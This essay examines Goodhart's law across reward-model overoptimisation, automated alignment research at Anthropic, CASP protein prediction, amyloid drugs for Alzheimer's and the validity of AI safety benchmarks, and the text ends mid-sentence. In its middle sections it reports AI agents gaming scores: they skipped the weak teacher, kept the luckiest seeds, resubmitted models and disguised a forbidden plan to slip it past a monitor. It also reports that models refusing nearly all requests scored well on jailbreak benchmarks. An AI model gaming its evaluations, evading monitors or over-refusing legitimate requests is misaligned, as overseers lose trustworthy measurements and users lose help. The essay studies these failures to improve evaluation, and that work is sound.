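Selection can also do worse than chance if the errors are largest where the goal is lowest. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the expected goal falls to its minimum as the score rises. The expected goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so tail thickness isn't all that matters. They use *strong* only for this outcome and *weak* for cases where the goal merely stays short of its maximum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" for any case in which M and G become negatively correlated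 among the top scorers. The power-law column above is strong by the earlier definition and weak by the later one.

### Four variants of the law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2019) distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail, and random error is only one of them. In this *regressional* variant, selecting on a noisy score yields less than the score suggests, as when candidates that score 4 are worth 2 on average.

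In the *extremal* variant, the proxy relates to the goal differently at the extremes than over the ordinary range. In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, for example, they drew 100,000 recommendation algorithms for a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the algorithm shows. The proxy estimated the user's satisfaction but underestimated the drift. Across the algorithms, the proxy and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. But the algorithm with the highest proxy score, 61,099, gave a true satisfaction of 986, while the best available algorithm would have given 56,539.

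In the *causal* variant, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. Drugs that raise HDL cholesterol without preventing heart attacks seem to be an example. In the *adversarial* variant, someone with other aims learns what the proxy is and games it, as army units in Vietnam did when they inflated their body counts.

The variants need different remedies. Optimising the proxy less hard helps in the extremal case, because the proxy still tracks the goal over the ordinary range. It doesn't help in the causal case, where even a small improvement in the proxy does nothing for the goal. We can discover this only by testing whether changing the proxy changes the goal. Adversaries are harder to plan for, because they react to whatever remedy we choose.

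### Overoptimising a learned reward

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Developers of language models often can't write down the reward they want, so they collect people's judgements of the model's answers and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. The language model then learns to give answers that score well with the reward model, whose scores are a proxy for people's judgements.

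In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained reward models on the judgements of a "gold standard" reward, optimised language models against them, and scored the results by the gold standard. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports that the language models' performance followed a Goodhart curve, rising at first and then falling as optimisation continued. The effect was less pronounced with larger reward models and more training data. Because the gold standard was itself a model, the experiment shows how one model's scores diverge from another's. Divergence from human judgement might begin at an earlier or later stage of optimisation.

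Karwowski and colleagues looked for the same curve in small artificial worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross, where they could specify the true reward exactly. They made proxy rewards that differed from it by varying amounts and trained agents on them with increasing optimisation pressure. Overoptimisation was common. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of their experiments, but in the rest they could maximise the proxy without reducing the true reward.

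They explain this geometrically, treating everything the agent could do as a region with flat sides and each reward as a direction of travel. If the directions of the proxy and the goal are less than 90 degrees apart, an agent in the middle of the region that moves towards the proxy also moves towards the goal. Eventually it reaches a side, which is the limit of what is possible in that world. It can still gain proxy reward by sliding along the side, but this may lead it away from the goal. The smaller the angle between the two rewards, the less likely this is.

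From this they derived a rule for when to stop optimising. Someone who knows that the angle is at most θ can compute the point beyond which some reward within θ of the proxy might start to fall. Stopping there prevented the drop in every experiment. It also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world, because the true reward usually would not have fallen at that point. If the real angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds. A developer can estimate θ by checking some behaviour against the true goal, but this requires observing the true goal at least occasionally.

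*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes that developers need a principled limit on how hard they optimise general-purpose AI, because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. That premise is hard to dispute. The paper also suggests that the strong form of Goodhart's law plausibly holds by default under strong optimisation. This seems to go beyond the evidence, because the theorems show what follows from particular distributions of goal and error, and nobody has shown that AI training resembles the bad ones.

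### Nine agents and one score

Two 2026 studies from Anthropic show what happens when alignment proxies are optimised much more heavily than human researchers can manage. In both, copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked as *automated alignment researchers*, proposing methods, running experiments and trying to raise a score.

The score in the April study came from *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a strong model learns only from a weaker model's judgements. How closely this resembles people supervising systems more capable than themselves is open to dispute. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

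PGR = (student taught by the weak model − weak model) / (student taught with correct answers − weak model).

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60 per cent of questions right, and the strong student would get 80 per cent if it learned from correct answers. A method that brings the student to 70 per cent using only the teacher's labels has a PGR of 0.5.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and the student had four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after working a combined 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

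The agents never saw the correct answers to the test questions, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time, so they were in effect optimising against the test set. The researchers therefore tried two of the agents' best methods on different tasks, checking mathematical answers and checking computer code. They tuned some settings but did not change the methods. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, with the code result about double that of the human-tuned methods. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. Wen and colleagues say it failed because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code than for maths.

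The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which is within noise. Two details weaken this as evidence against transfer. The summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but the full write-up identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78. The researchers also suspect they implemented it poorly, since they had tried only one simple way of extracting the large model's own opinion. They still concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data the agents worked with.

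Some of the agents also gamed the score. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On the coding task, one ran the code against tests and used the results to tell whether it worked. Another approach was to group the programs by which AI model had written them and work out which groups contained more mistakes. Agents also tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught. They had chosen the chat task for the main search because it was harder to game. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was severe, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With a looser limit, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same tricks.

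This single experiment shows both the regressional and adversarial variants. Keeping the luckiest start is regressional because it selects for error. The adversarial case is an agent that skips the teacher, which gets a high PGR without doing any weak-to-strong supervision, so its score doesn't measure progress on the intended problem.

### Ten failures and several scores

Anthropic concluded that agents should test their ideas on several datasets while they work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a study in which agents did this. It covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), power seeking, and compliance with *jailbreaks* (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training). For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours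 to find a way to train a small open model not to misbehave in that way. Each attempt had about half an hour on one processor.

The agents had to raise three to five benchmark scores together. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the *headroom*, the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, a method closed:

headroom closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

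They combined these with a geometric mean, which scores uneven results lower than an ordinary average does. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 5 per cent on another gets √(0.8 × 0.05), or 20 per cent, instead of 42.5 per cent. If it closes none of the gap on one benchmark, its total is zero.

Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26 per cent of the headroom, for sycophancy, and 96 per cent, for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). They also kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The hidden tests varied in difficulty. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions planted in the material it is reading, the hidden test moved from text to tasks with software tools. For power seeking, it was a different set of games from a benchmark the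 agents were already optimising, which is a much smaller change.

The researchers also ran Petri, an automated behavioural audit that grades a model on the worst thing it does in each conversation. The new methods improved on the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length, and did so again on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Petri is the better test here because they had used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit.

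To test whether the variety of benchmarks produced this result, Chen and colleagues gave agents only one. For prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the headroom on the benchmark it was optimised for, but 2.0 per cent and minus 11.9 per cent on the two others from the usual set. They repeated the test for jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each optimising a different benchmark. All three teams succeeded on their own benchmark, but on the tests they hadn't seen, the average change from each team's winning method was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

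The jailbreak teams also show how a safety score can mislead. A model that refuses every request does very well on a benchmark that counts refusals of harmful ones. The researchers used a check to reject methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1 per cent of the headroom, compared with 28.6 per cent for those that passed. One of the rejected models answered only 6 per cent of harmless requests. Without the check, the search would have rewarded the agents for producing models that refused too much to be useful.

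Another result bears on how far to push. For two failures, the researchers audited methods from different points in the ranking, with these results on Petri's scale of 1 to 10, where lower is safer:

| | Untrained model | Near the bottom | 10th percentile | Near the middle | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

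A middling method was about as safe as the winner, although the agents went on to find methods with much higher benchmark scores. This looks like the exponential column in the earlier table, where further selection stops helping but does no harm. With only four methods audited for each failure, Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question, and the evidence is too limited to support a general rule.

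The search also seems to have reduced general ability by as much as the safeguards allowed. A method failed the check on general ability only if the model did clearly worse on one of three tests, and the samples were small enough that a drop of less than about 11 points could pass. The score for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop is within the margin of error, but all ten scores are unlikely to have fallen by chance.

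The researchers caught cheating less often than in April, flagging 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents copied the format of a benchmark into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed it. None of these attempts became a reported method. The count excludes any cheating the monitor missed, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to hide.

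The August study also included a test closer to production. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it tested over 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model's score to 65 per cent. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

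This result is less impressive than it looks because the agent was optimising for Petri, the same audit that produced the score. In the main experiments, the audit was an independent test. This experiment had no comparable test, though it did include checks for over-refusal and for whether the model was more often aware of being evaluated. If Anthropic's production training didn't aim at this particular audit, the two scores aren't directly comparable, and the seven-point gap may understate how far apart the models are. Chen and colleagues say that the finding covers only the ten failures they measured and does not directly apply to overall alignment.

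### Several proxies, a held-out test and a limit

Together, the theory and experiments suggest that people can optimise a proxy fairly hard if they use several distinct proxies, withhold a test from whoever is optimising, and stop at some limit.

Using several proxies helps partly because averaging them reduces error. Suppose we average four scores, each equal to G plus its own independent error, with all the variances equal to 1. The variance of the averaged error is then a quarter, and a candidate whose average is 4 has an expected G of 3.2, compared with 2 for a candidate with a single score of 4. Majka and El-Mhamdi propose research on combining proxies for this reason. But averaging reduces only the errors that the proxies don't share, and finding proxies with different errors is harder than finding many proxies. Refusing every request raises a model's score on any jailbreak benchmark,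 so a test with harmless requests exposed this problem where another jailbreak benchmark would not have.

A held-out test shows whether a gain was specific to the scores that produced it. Such a test revealed the failure of the methods optimised for one benchmark, which had scored very well on that benchmark. Researchers can also stop optimising when the held-out result stops improving, without knowing anything about the tails of the error. But each time they use the test to decide whether to continue or which method to keep, they select partly for its errors as well, so they need another test that has played no part in any decision.

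The held-out tests are also proxies, so a gain that carries over from four benchmarks to a fifth, or to an audit, does not show that a deployed model would behave better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations are only proxies for misbehaviour in deployment, and they did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. The tests may also share errors. In the main experiments, a Claude model carried out the audit and judged it, so both steps could miss behaviour that Claude models tend to overlook. A model that recognises when it is being tested could do well on all the tests.

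Even an imperfect held-out proxy seems useful for rejecting bad methods. A method that fails on the next benchmark is unlikely to work in deployment, and it is much better to find that out beforehand. But passing is only modest evidence that a method will work. The drug torcetrapib, for example, moved two distinct proxies, HDL and LDL cholesterol, in the right direction and still raised the death rate.

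## How outcome data corrected fields, or failed to

Held-out tests are still proxies, so researchers have to observe the target itself to learn whether their work has brought them closer to it. Cardiologists did this in the arrhythmia trial by counting deaths. Outcome data do not always settle a question as quickly as they did in that trial. Alzheimer's researchers have had results from large trials for more than a decade and still disagree about what the results mean.

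Four properties seem to determine whether outcome data correct a field. The data should be independent of the proxy, since a measurement that shares the proxy's errors will confirm them. The people making predictions should not see the data beforehand, or they may fit their methods to the answers, even unintentionally. The data should arrive often, so that no single odd result settles the question. Finally, researchers should risk their funding or reputation if they ignore the data, since those who can safely set aside a bad result will often find a reason to do so.

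### Protein structures and CASP

A protein is a chain of amino acids that must fold into the right three-dimensional shape to do its job. Biologists can read the sequence from a gene, but finding the shape takes slow laboratory work, such as firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein. For half a century researchers tried to compute the shape from the sequence instead. Reproducing known structures was weak evidence that a program worked, because researchers might have tuned it on those structures.

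Every two years since 1994, CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested programs that predict protein structure on structures that are not yet public. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who were among the assessors of the 2020 round, call the experiment doubly blind in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021).

A CASP round uses proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved or are about to solve. The organisers post the proteins' sequences online, which in 2020 they did from May to August (CASP, *14th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques*). Research groups usually have three weeks to send in a predicted structure, while automatic servers have 72 hours. Once the experimental structure is available, the organisers score each prediction against it, and independent assessors analyse the results. CASP then publishes all the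 predictions and analyses and holds a conference. The 2020 round drew 97 groups and more than 67,000 predictions, according to the organisers' overview, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021).

The main score is GDT_TS, the Global Distance Test Total Score. It depends on how many of the protein's central carbon atoms, one for each amino acid, the prediction puts near their true positions. A program lays the prediction over the experimental structure and finds the percentage of these atoms that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of where they should be. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom.) As *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains, the score is the average of the four percentages:

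GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4.

A prediction scores 75 if 50 per cent of its atoms are within 1 ångström of their positions in the experimental structure, 70 per cent within 2, 85 per cent within 4 and 95 per cent within 8. A score above 50 usually means that the path of the chain is right. The organisers did not expect anyone to score above about 90, because experimental structures also contain errors.

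Some proteins resemble one whose structure is already known, which gives a modeller a starting point, but the hardest have no detectable relative. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* describes early results on these proteins as very poor, with good models of small ones coming later, and *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* calls difficult proteins intractable until 2016. The table shows this record beside a second CASP score, for predicting contacts, which are pairs of amino acids that touch when the chain folds. The score here covers pairs that are far apart along the chain.

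| Rounds | Most confident long-range contact predictions that were right | Best structures for the hardest proteins |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2014 | About 20%, with no significant improvement | Poor, apart from some small proteins |
| 2016 | Just under 50% | Little affected by the better contacts |
| 2018 | About 70% | GDT_TS above 60 |
| 2020 | No further improvement | GDT_TS about 85 |

In CASP, contacts were a proxy for structure, and the two scores diverged twice. In 2016 contact prediction improved sharply, but not enough to make much difference to the structures. In 2020 contact prediction did not improve while the structures improved enormously, probably because the leading groups had turned to predicting distances instead. Anyone who followed only the contact score would have taken 2016 for the breakthrough and 2020 for a disappointment. Because CASP also scored structures, people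 could avoid that mistake.

The 2020 result came mostly from AlphaFold 2, a neural network built by the AI company DeepMind. For about two-thirds of the 96 structures that the assessors scored, the best model scored above 90, which the organisers consider competitive with experiment. The results also undermined the organisers' assumption that methods based on data could never reach atomic accuracy unaided. They had added a category for refining rough models with simulated physics in 2008 because of that assumption. AlphaFold 2 reached atomic accuracy directly, and no refined model came close.

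Progress was uneven even with good outcome data. For fourteen years researchers could see from the contact scores that they were stuck, but not how to improve. Once a better method appeared, others learned from it quickly. DeepMind also won in 2018 and released no code, yet by 2020 other groups had substantially surpassed its 2018 performance.

CASP's own tests could also mislead. One category tested programs that estimate which of several models of a protein is most accurate before anyone knows the true structure. The programs seemed useful, typically choosing a model within about ten points of the best. During the pandemic, the CASP community used such programs on ten coronavirus proteins of unknown structure, and the programs disagreed widely. When laboratories solved two of the structures, the AlphaFold group's models were by far the most accurate. Only one program had ranked an AlphaFold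 model first, and for only one protein. Two structures are not many, but the organisers concluded that they should rethink the category.

### Prediction and explanation

Kryshtafovych and colleagues say that AlphaFold 2 solved the problem of computing a protein's structure from its sequence, at least for single, ordered proteins. Progress on complexes of several proteins was small that year. Some researchers deny that AlphaFold 2 solved the "protein folding problem", because it learns from the sequences of related proteins, which a protein does not use when it folds, and because it does not model how a protein folds.

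The organisers have a fairly good reply to the point about related proteins. On the hardest proteins in 2020, accuracy did not fall when fewer related sequences were available. In a larger sample, DeepMind found some loss of accuracy with fewer than about thirty related sequences, but some predictions from a single sequence were still highly accurate.

AlphaFold 2 doesn't explain how any particular protein folds. It accurately modelled parts of proteins that bind zinc although there was no zinc in the calculation, which suggests that it had not learned the physical forces in the usual sense. The organisers reject a 1968 argument that a protein has too many possible shapes to find the right one without a specific pathway. They call this a fallacy because the protein's energy falls as it folds and so guides it, and they point out that people have designed many proteins that fold, without designing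 pathways for them. That may show that a pathway need not be written into the sequence, but it doesn't explain how any particular protein folds either.

CASP therefore helped the field move toward predicting structures. But outcome data can correct a field only about what they measure, and CASP compared only the finished shapes, so it could not have shown whether anyone was getting closer to explaining folding.

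### Amyloid plaque

In Alzheimer's disease, a protein fragment called amyloid-beta builds up into plaques in the brain. According to the *amyloid cascade hypothesis*, set out by Hardy and Higgins in 1992, this build-up starts the disease, leading to abnormal deposits of another protein, tau, and then to nerve cell death and memory loss. If the hypothesis is right, removing amyloid early enough should slow the decline. Doctors can see plaque on a brain scan, which makes it a convenient proxy.

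Drug companies have run large trials of seven antibodies against amyloid in people with early symptoms of Alzheimer's. *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies in early Alzheimer's disease* (Santos and da Silva, 2026) collects the scan results. Most are in centiloids, a scale on which 0 is typical of healthy young adults and 100 is typical of people with Alzheimer's.

| Antibody | Effect on plaque | Patients who fell below the threshold for plaque |
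|---|---|---|
| Bapineuzumab | None removed | Not applicable |
| Solanezumab | None removed | Not applicable |
| Crenezumab | No significant change | Not reported |
| Gantenerumab (two trials) | Down 66 and 56 against placebo after 116 weeks | 28% and 27% |
| Aducanumab, high dose (two trials) | Down 64 and 54 against placebo after 78 weeks | 48% and 31% |
| Lecanemab | Down 59 against placebo after 18 months | 67% |
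| Donanemab | Down 88 from the start after 76 weeks | 80% |

The thresholds differ somewhat, so the last column is only a rough comparison. Regulators have never approved any of the first four drugs. Gantenerumab is the hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis, because it removed a good deal of plaque but its trials showed no clear benefit. Aducanumab's two trials, which had nearly the same design, gave conflicting results on whether it slowed decline.

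The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in 2021, through accelerated approval, judging that plaque reduction was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. According to the Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025), several large trials had by then shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow decline. Three of the FDA's advisers resigned. The drug cost $56,000 a year, and the public insurer Medicare restricted its coverage. A Congressional investigation faulted both the scientific case and the approval process. The drug left the market in 2024. The Institute, a think tank that favours wider use of well-tested surrogates, calls the episode "a years-long detour for the field".

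Lecanemab and donanemab then slowed decline measurably. Their trials measured decline on the CDR-SB, an 18-point scale on which a higher score means worse dementia. After 18 months, patients on lecanemab had declined 0.45 points less than those on placebo (95 per cent confidence interval 0.23 to 0.67). For donanemab, the difference was 0.67 points after 76 weeks among patients with low or medium levels of tau. Both benefits are smaller than the change researchers estimate matters to a patient, which is about 1 point for people with mild cognitive impairment and 2 for those with mild dementia. Scans also showed swelling or fluid in the brains of 12.6 per cent of patients on lecanemab and 24 per cent of those on donanemab.

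The benefit of clearing plaque may be limited in a trial of this length. Ackley and colleagues, cited by Santos and da Silva, combined several trials and estimated that removing 10 centiloids reduces decline by about 0.06 CDR-SB points. If the relation is linear, removing all the plaque from a typical patient would reduce decline by about 0.6 points, still less than 1. The estimate assumes that the drugs affect the mind only through amyloid, much as Prentice required of a surrogate.

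### Diversion or stepping stone

In April 2026 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published a review of 17 trials of drugs that remove amyloid, with 20,342 participants. The review found that the drugs had a trivial effect on cognition and dementia severity at 18 months. It concluded that removing amyloid does not seem to bring meaningful benefits and that researchers should look for other mechanisms. On this reading, the field spent about three decades improving a proxy when doing so could do little for patients.

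Many Alzheimer's researchers objected to the averaging. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) pointed out that 15 of the 17 trials tested drugs that had failed or left the market. *Beyond the Cochrane review* argues that pooling them with lecanemab and donanemab diluted the benefit of the two that work. Tijms, van Harten and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Analytical framing of Amyloid beta monoclonal antibody trials in Alzheimer's disease*. The review team replied in a *Letter to the editor* that gantenerumab and aducanumab had also removed amyloid, and that they had analysed each of the seven antibodies separately as well as together.

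The critics are right that an average which includes drugs that removed no plaque cannot show what removing plaque does, as Santos and da Silva also conclude. But separating out the better drugs helps the case for amyloid less than one might expect. An earlier analysis of lecanemab and aducanumab alone found an effect on the CDR-SB of 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.12 for all the antibodies in the Cochrane review. It came too early to include donanemab, which has the largest measured effect.

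Those who see amyloid as a stepping stone say the early drugs were too weak or were given too late, after the damage had spread. Donanemab, which clears the most plaque, has the largest measured effect. It also seemed to do more for patients with less tau, though that comparison was made after the fact. The work also produced tools, as the defence of the streetlight would predict. Doctors must now confirm the disease biologically before they prescribe these antibodies, and amyloid scans are one way to do it.

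Clearing a lot of plaque probably does slow the disease a little, so plaque is a better proxy than the early failures suggested. Whether the focus on amyloid was a diversion depends on what the same money would have achieved elsewhere, and evidence on that is only starting to come in. Nearly 75 per cent of the 158 drugs now in trials are aimed at something other than amyloid or tau, according to *New Diranersen Data at CTAD Mark Continued Progress Toward Combination Therapies* (2026), a statement from ADDF, a charity that funds Alzheimer's drugs. The case that amyloid was a diversion will be far stronger if several of these drugs do much better than donanemab, but if they fail, defenders of the amyloid focus will be able to say that nothing else would have worked sooner.

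### Delay, noise and who could discount a result

In CASP, a group learns within months whether its prediction was right. The 2020 round produced 96 scored structures, so a group that could explain away a poor prediction for one still had to account for the others. In Alzheimer's disease, a scan can show whether a drug is removing plaque well before a trial can show whether it helps patients, which takes at least 18 months. Cochrane found only 17 trials that met its criteria, spread over seven drugs. Researchers could attribute each failure to the particular antibody, dose or group of patients.

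The trial results were also noisy. Cochrane's figures imply that patients' CDR-SB scores vary with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. A trial then needs about 450 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 points, which is lecanemab's effect. With 100 in each group, the chance is only about 25%. A sponsor who dismisses a small failed trial as inconclusive may well be right, but for the same reason people can go on believing for a long time in a drug that does nothing.

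Longer follow-up has not removed the ambiguity, because after 18 months the placebo patients in the lecanemab trial could take the drug too. In the trial's extension, patients who started late did not catch up with those who started early, which is some evidence of a lasting benefit. The makers' most recent figures, in Eisai and Biogen's *New Five-Year Lecanemab Data from Clarity AD Study Long-Term Extension* (2026), compare treated patients with people in two outside studies. At five years the benefit is 2.05 points against one study and 2.54 against the other. The choice of comparison group changes the result by 0.49 points, which is more than the whole effect the trial measured against placebo. The figures also cover only 351 of the 898 patients who began on lecanemab, and people who stay on a drug for five years may be those who were doing well anyway.

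Entrants to CASP don't decide what counts as success. Laboratories determine the protein structures experimentally, independent assessors score the predictions, and the scores are public. In Alzheimer's disease, companies paid for all 17 trials and decided whether to continue with a drug after a bad result. Failed trials were expensive, but they counted mainly against the drug, and researchers could keep the amyloid hypothesis by saying that the antibody had bound the wrong form of amyloid or that the patients were too ill. In 2021 the regulator also discounted the outcome data when it accepted plaque reduction in their place.

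Delay also affects which problems people work on. The Institute for Progress cites a 2015 study of cancer drugs which estimated that each year cut from a drug's time to market raises private research spending by 7 to 23 per cent. Problems whose outcomes take longest to appear will tend to have fewer attempts to learn from.

### When an explanation for failure is legitimate

It would be a mistake to reject every explanation that someone offers after a failure. CASP's organisers offered several in 2020. Two proteins whose structures laboratories had determined by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) got very low scores. An outside group looked into them and found that one protein moves between shapes, so the prediction may have matched one of these. For the other, the best predictions fitted the NMR measurements better than the official structure did. The organisers had good reason to accept these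 explanations, because someone had checked them against data that played no part in the prediction. (A developer who blames a deployed AI model's misconduct on an unusual prompt owes a similar check.)

The claim that the early Alzheimer's drugs were too weak passes this test for three of them. Scans showed that bapineuzumab, solanezumab and crenezumab removed no plaque, so their failure is little evidence of whether removing plaque helps. But if their failure could not count against plaque removal, then the eight of Cochrane's 17 trials that studied these drugs never tested it.

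The claim is weaker for gantenerumab. Its average reduction in plaque was close to lecanemab's, so defenders of the claim have to argue that the outcome depended on how quickly the plaque was cleared, or on how many patients ended up with almost none. That could be true, since only about 28 per cent of patients got below the threshold. But the defenders chose this measure after seeing which drug had failed, so another trial would have to confirm it.

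An explanation also deserves more credit if it leads to a new test that it could fail. AriBio's drug AR1001 showed no benefit after 26 weeks, and researchers speculated that it might do better in a longer trial (BioSpace, *Alzheimer's field looks beyond amyloid as biopharma converges at CTAD 2026*, 2026). The company ran a 52-week trial and reported a success in November 2026. Biogen's diranersen, which lowers tau, missed its main goal of showing that higher doses work better. The lowest dose seemed to do best, and Biogen plans a larger trial that could show whether that was luck. Cognito Therapeutics also missed its goal, but it intends to apply for approval based on a good result in a subgroup (BioSpace, *CTAD 2026*, 2026). Any trial with enough subgroups will have one that did well by chance, so Cognito would be asking the FDA to accept its explanation before anyone has tested it.

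Santos and da Silva add that people should apply their doubts evenly. Patients in these trials could sometimes guess from its side effects that they were on the drug, which might have distorted their scores in either direction, so a critic can't use this only to discount the benefits. Likewise, someone who dismisses a small average benefit because the antibodies are too different to average should not quote their average rate of brain swelling.

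The claim that treatment came too late is still untested. A trial of solanezumab in people without symptoms failed, but amyloid kept rising in both groups, so the trial could not show whether clearing plaque early would help. Two ongoing trials, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 of donanemab and AHEAD 3-45 of lecanemab, give people without symptoms a drug known to remove plaque. If the drugs clear the plaque and patients decline as fast as those on placebo, supporters of the amyloid hypothesis could still say that treatment should have begun even earlier. They would be more convincing if they specified now how early treatment must begin.

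## Whether alignment tests predict what deployed models do

AI developers should be able to get outcome data much faster than Alzheimer's researchers can. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, so a developer could learn within weeks whether a model that did well on safety tests also behaves well in use. Measurement specialists call a test's ability to predict later outcomes *predictive validity*. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, describes it as the question of whether scores support claims about future behaviour.

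Most studies of safety benchmarks look at how designers built the tests or compare one test with another. Far fewer compare test results with what models did after release.

### What safety benchmarks contain

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks. In 143 (68 per cent), the model gets one message and gives one reply. In 170, the designers test only for risks they specified in advance, and in 166 the main result is a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguish more serious harms from less serious ones. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and say the counts are only indicative.

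These choices make a benchmark easy to run, but they leave out much of what happens in use. For example, a model may refuse a request at first and give in after ten messages. A pass rate also doesn't measure how often people make the request. Suppose a model wrongly complies with 5 per cent of each of two kinds of harmful request. If one kind makes up a thousandth of real conversations and the other a twentieth, the model will fail 5 times per 100,000 conversations on the first and 250 times on the second. Yu and colleagues suggest weighting benchmark results by real usage in this way. The calculation still assumes that the benchmark's requests are about as hard to handle as the real ones.

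If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models in a similar order. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. It grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, such as bias or refusal. Within the safety groups, the rankings often agreed only weakly. Sometimes two benchmarks with the same format agreed more closely than two with the same subject.

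Two bias benchmarks can agree weakly without either being wrong, because "bias" covers many things and each benchmark may capture a different one. But a developer who reports a single bias score can't assume that another test would support it. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. A HarmBench score measures a model's tendency to refuse only if that tendency is a single thing, and the paper describes tests of whether it is.

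Some people who build these benchmarks share the doubts. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five developers of safety benchmarks and finds that the tests were less useful for judging deployed systems than intended. The developers struggled to get raters to agree on what counts as unsafe and were unsure how to make results carry over to real use.

### Safety scores and general capability

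*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) reported that model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. A company could therefore present an improvement in capability as progress on safety. Later studies suggest that this correlation holds for only some safety scores.

| Safety score | Measure of capability | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General alignment factor across 877 scenarios | Epoch Capabilities Index | 19 | 0.72 |
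| R-Judge, balanced accuracy | MMLU, a knowledge test | 20 | 0.71 |
| R-Judge, share of safe records recognised as safe | MMLU | 20 | 0.16 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | MMLU and GPQA, a science test | 21 | −0.44 |
| The same, with more models | MMLU and GPQA | 40 | −0.16 |

The first row comes from *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), which tested 24 models in conversations designed so that behaving well had a downside. Models that did well on one kind of behaviour tended to do well on the others, so Petrova and Burden extracted a general factor, much as psychologists do with intelligence tests. Capability accounts for about half of the variation in that factor.

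The other rows come from *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026). In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an AI agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. *Balanced accuracy* averages the share of safe records and the share of unsafe records that the model labels correctly. The two R-Judge rows use the same models' answers, but the correlation with capability falls from 0.71 to 0.16 when only the safe records count. In the fictional scenarios, more capable models did worse, though this pattern weakened with a larger set of models.

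Correlations from small samples of models can easily mislead. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 with their first nine models but later found 0.16. An apparent trade-off between two benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared with 18 models.

They also found two ways in which a score can reward something other than safety. The standard R-Judge score is F1, which combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how often its "unsafe" labels are right. If a share π of the records are unsafe, a program that labels everything unsafe gets

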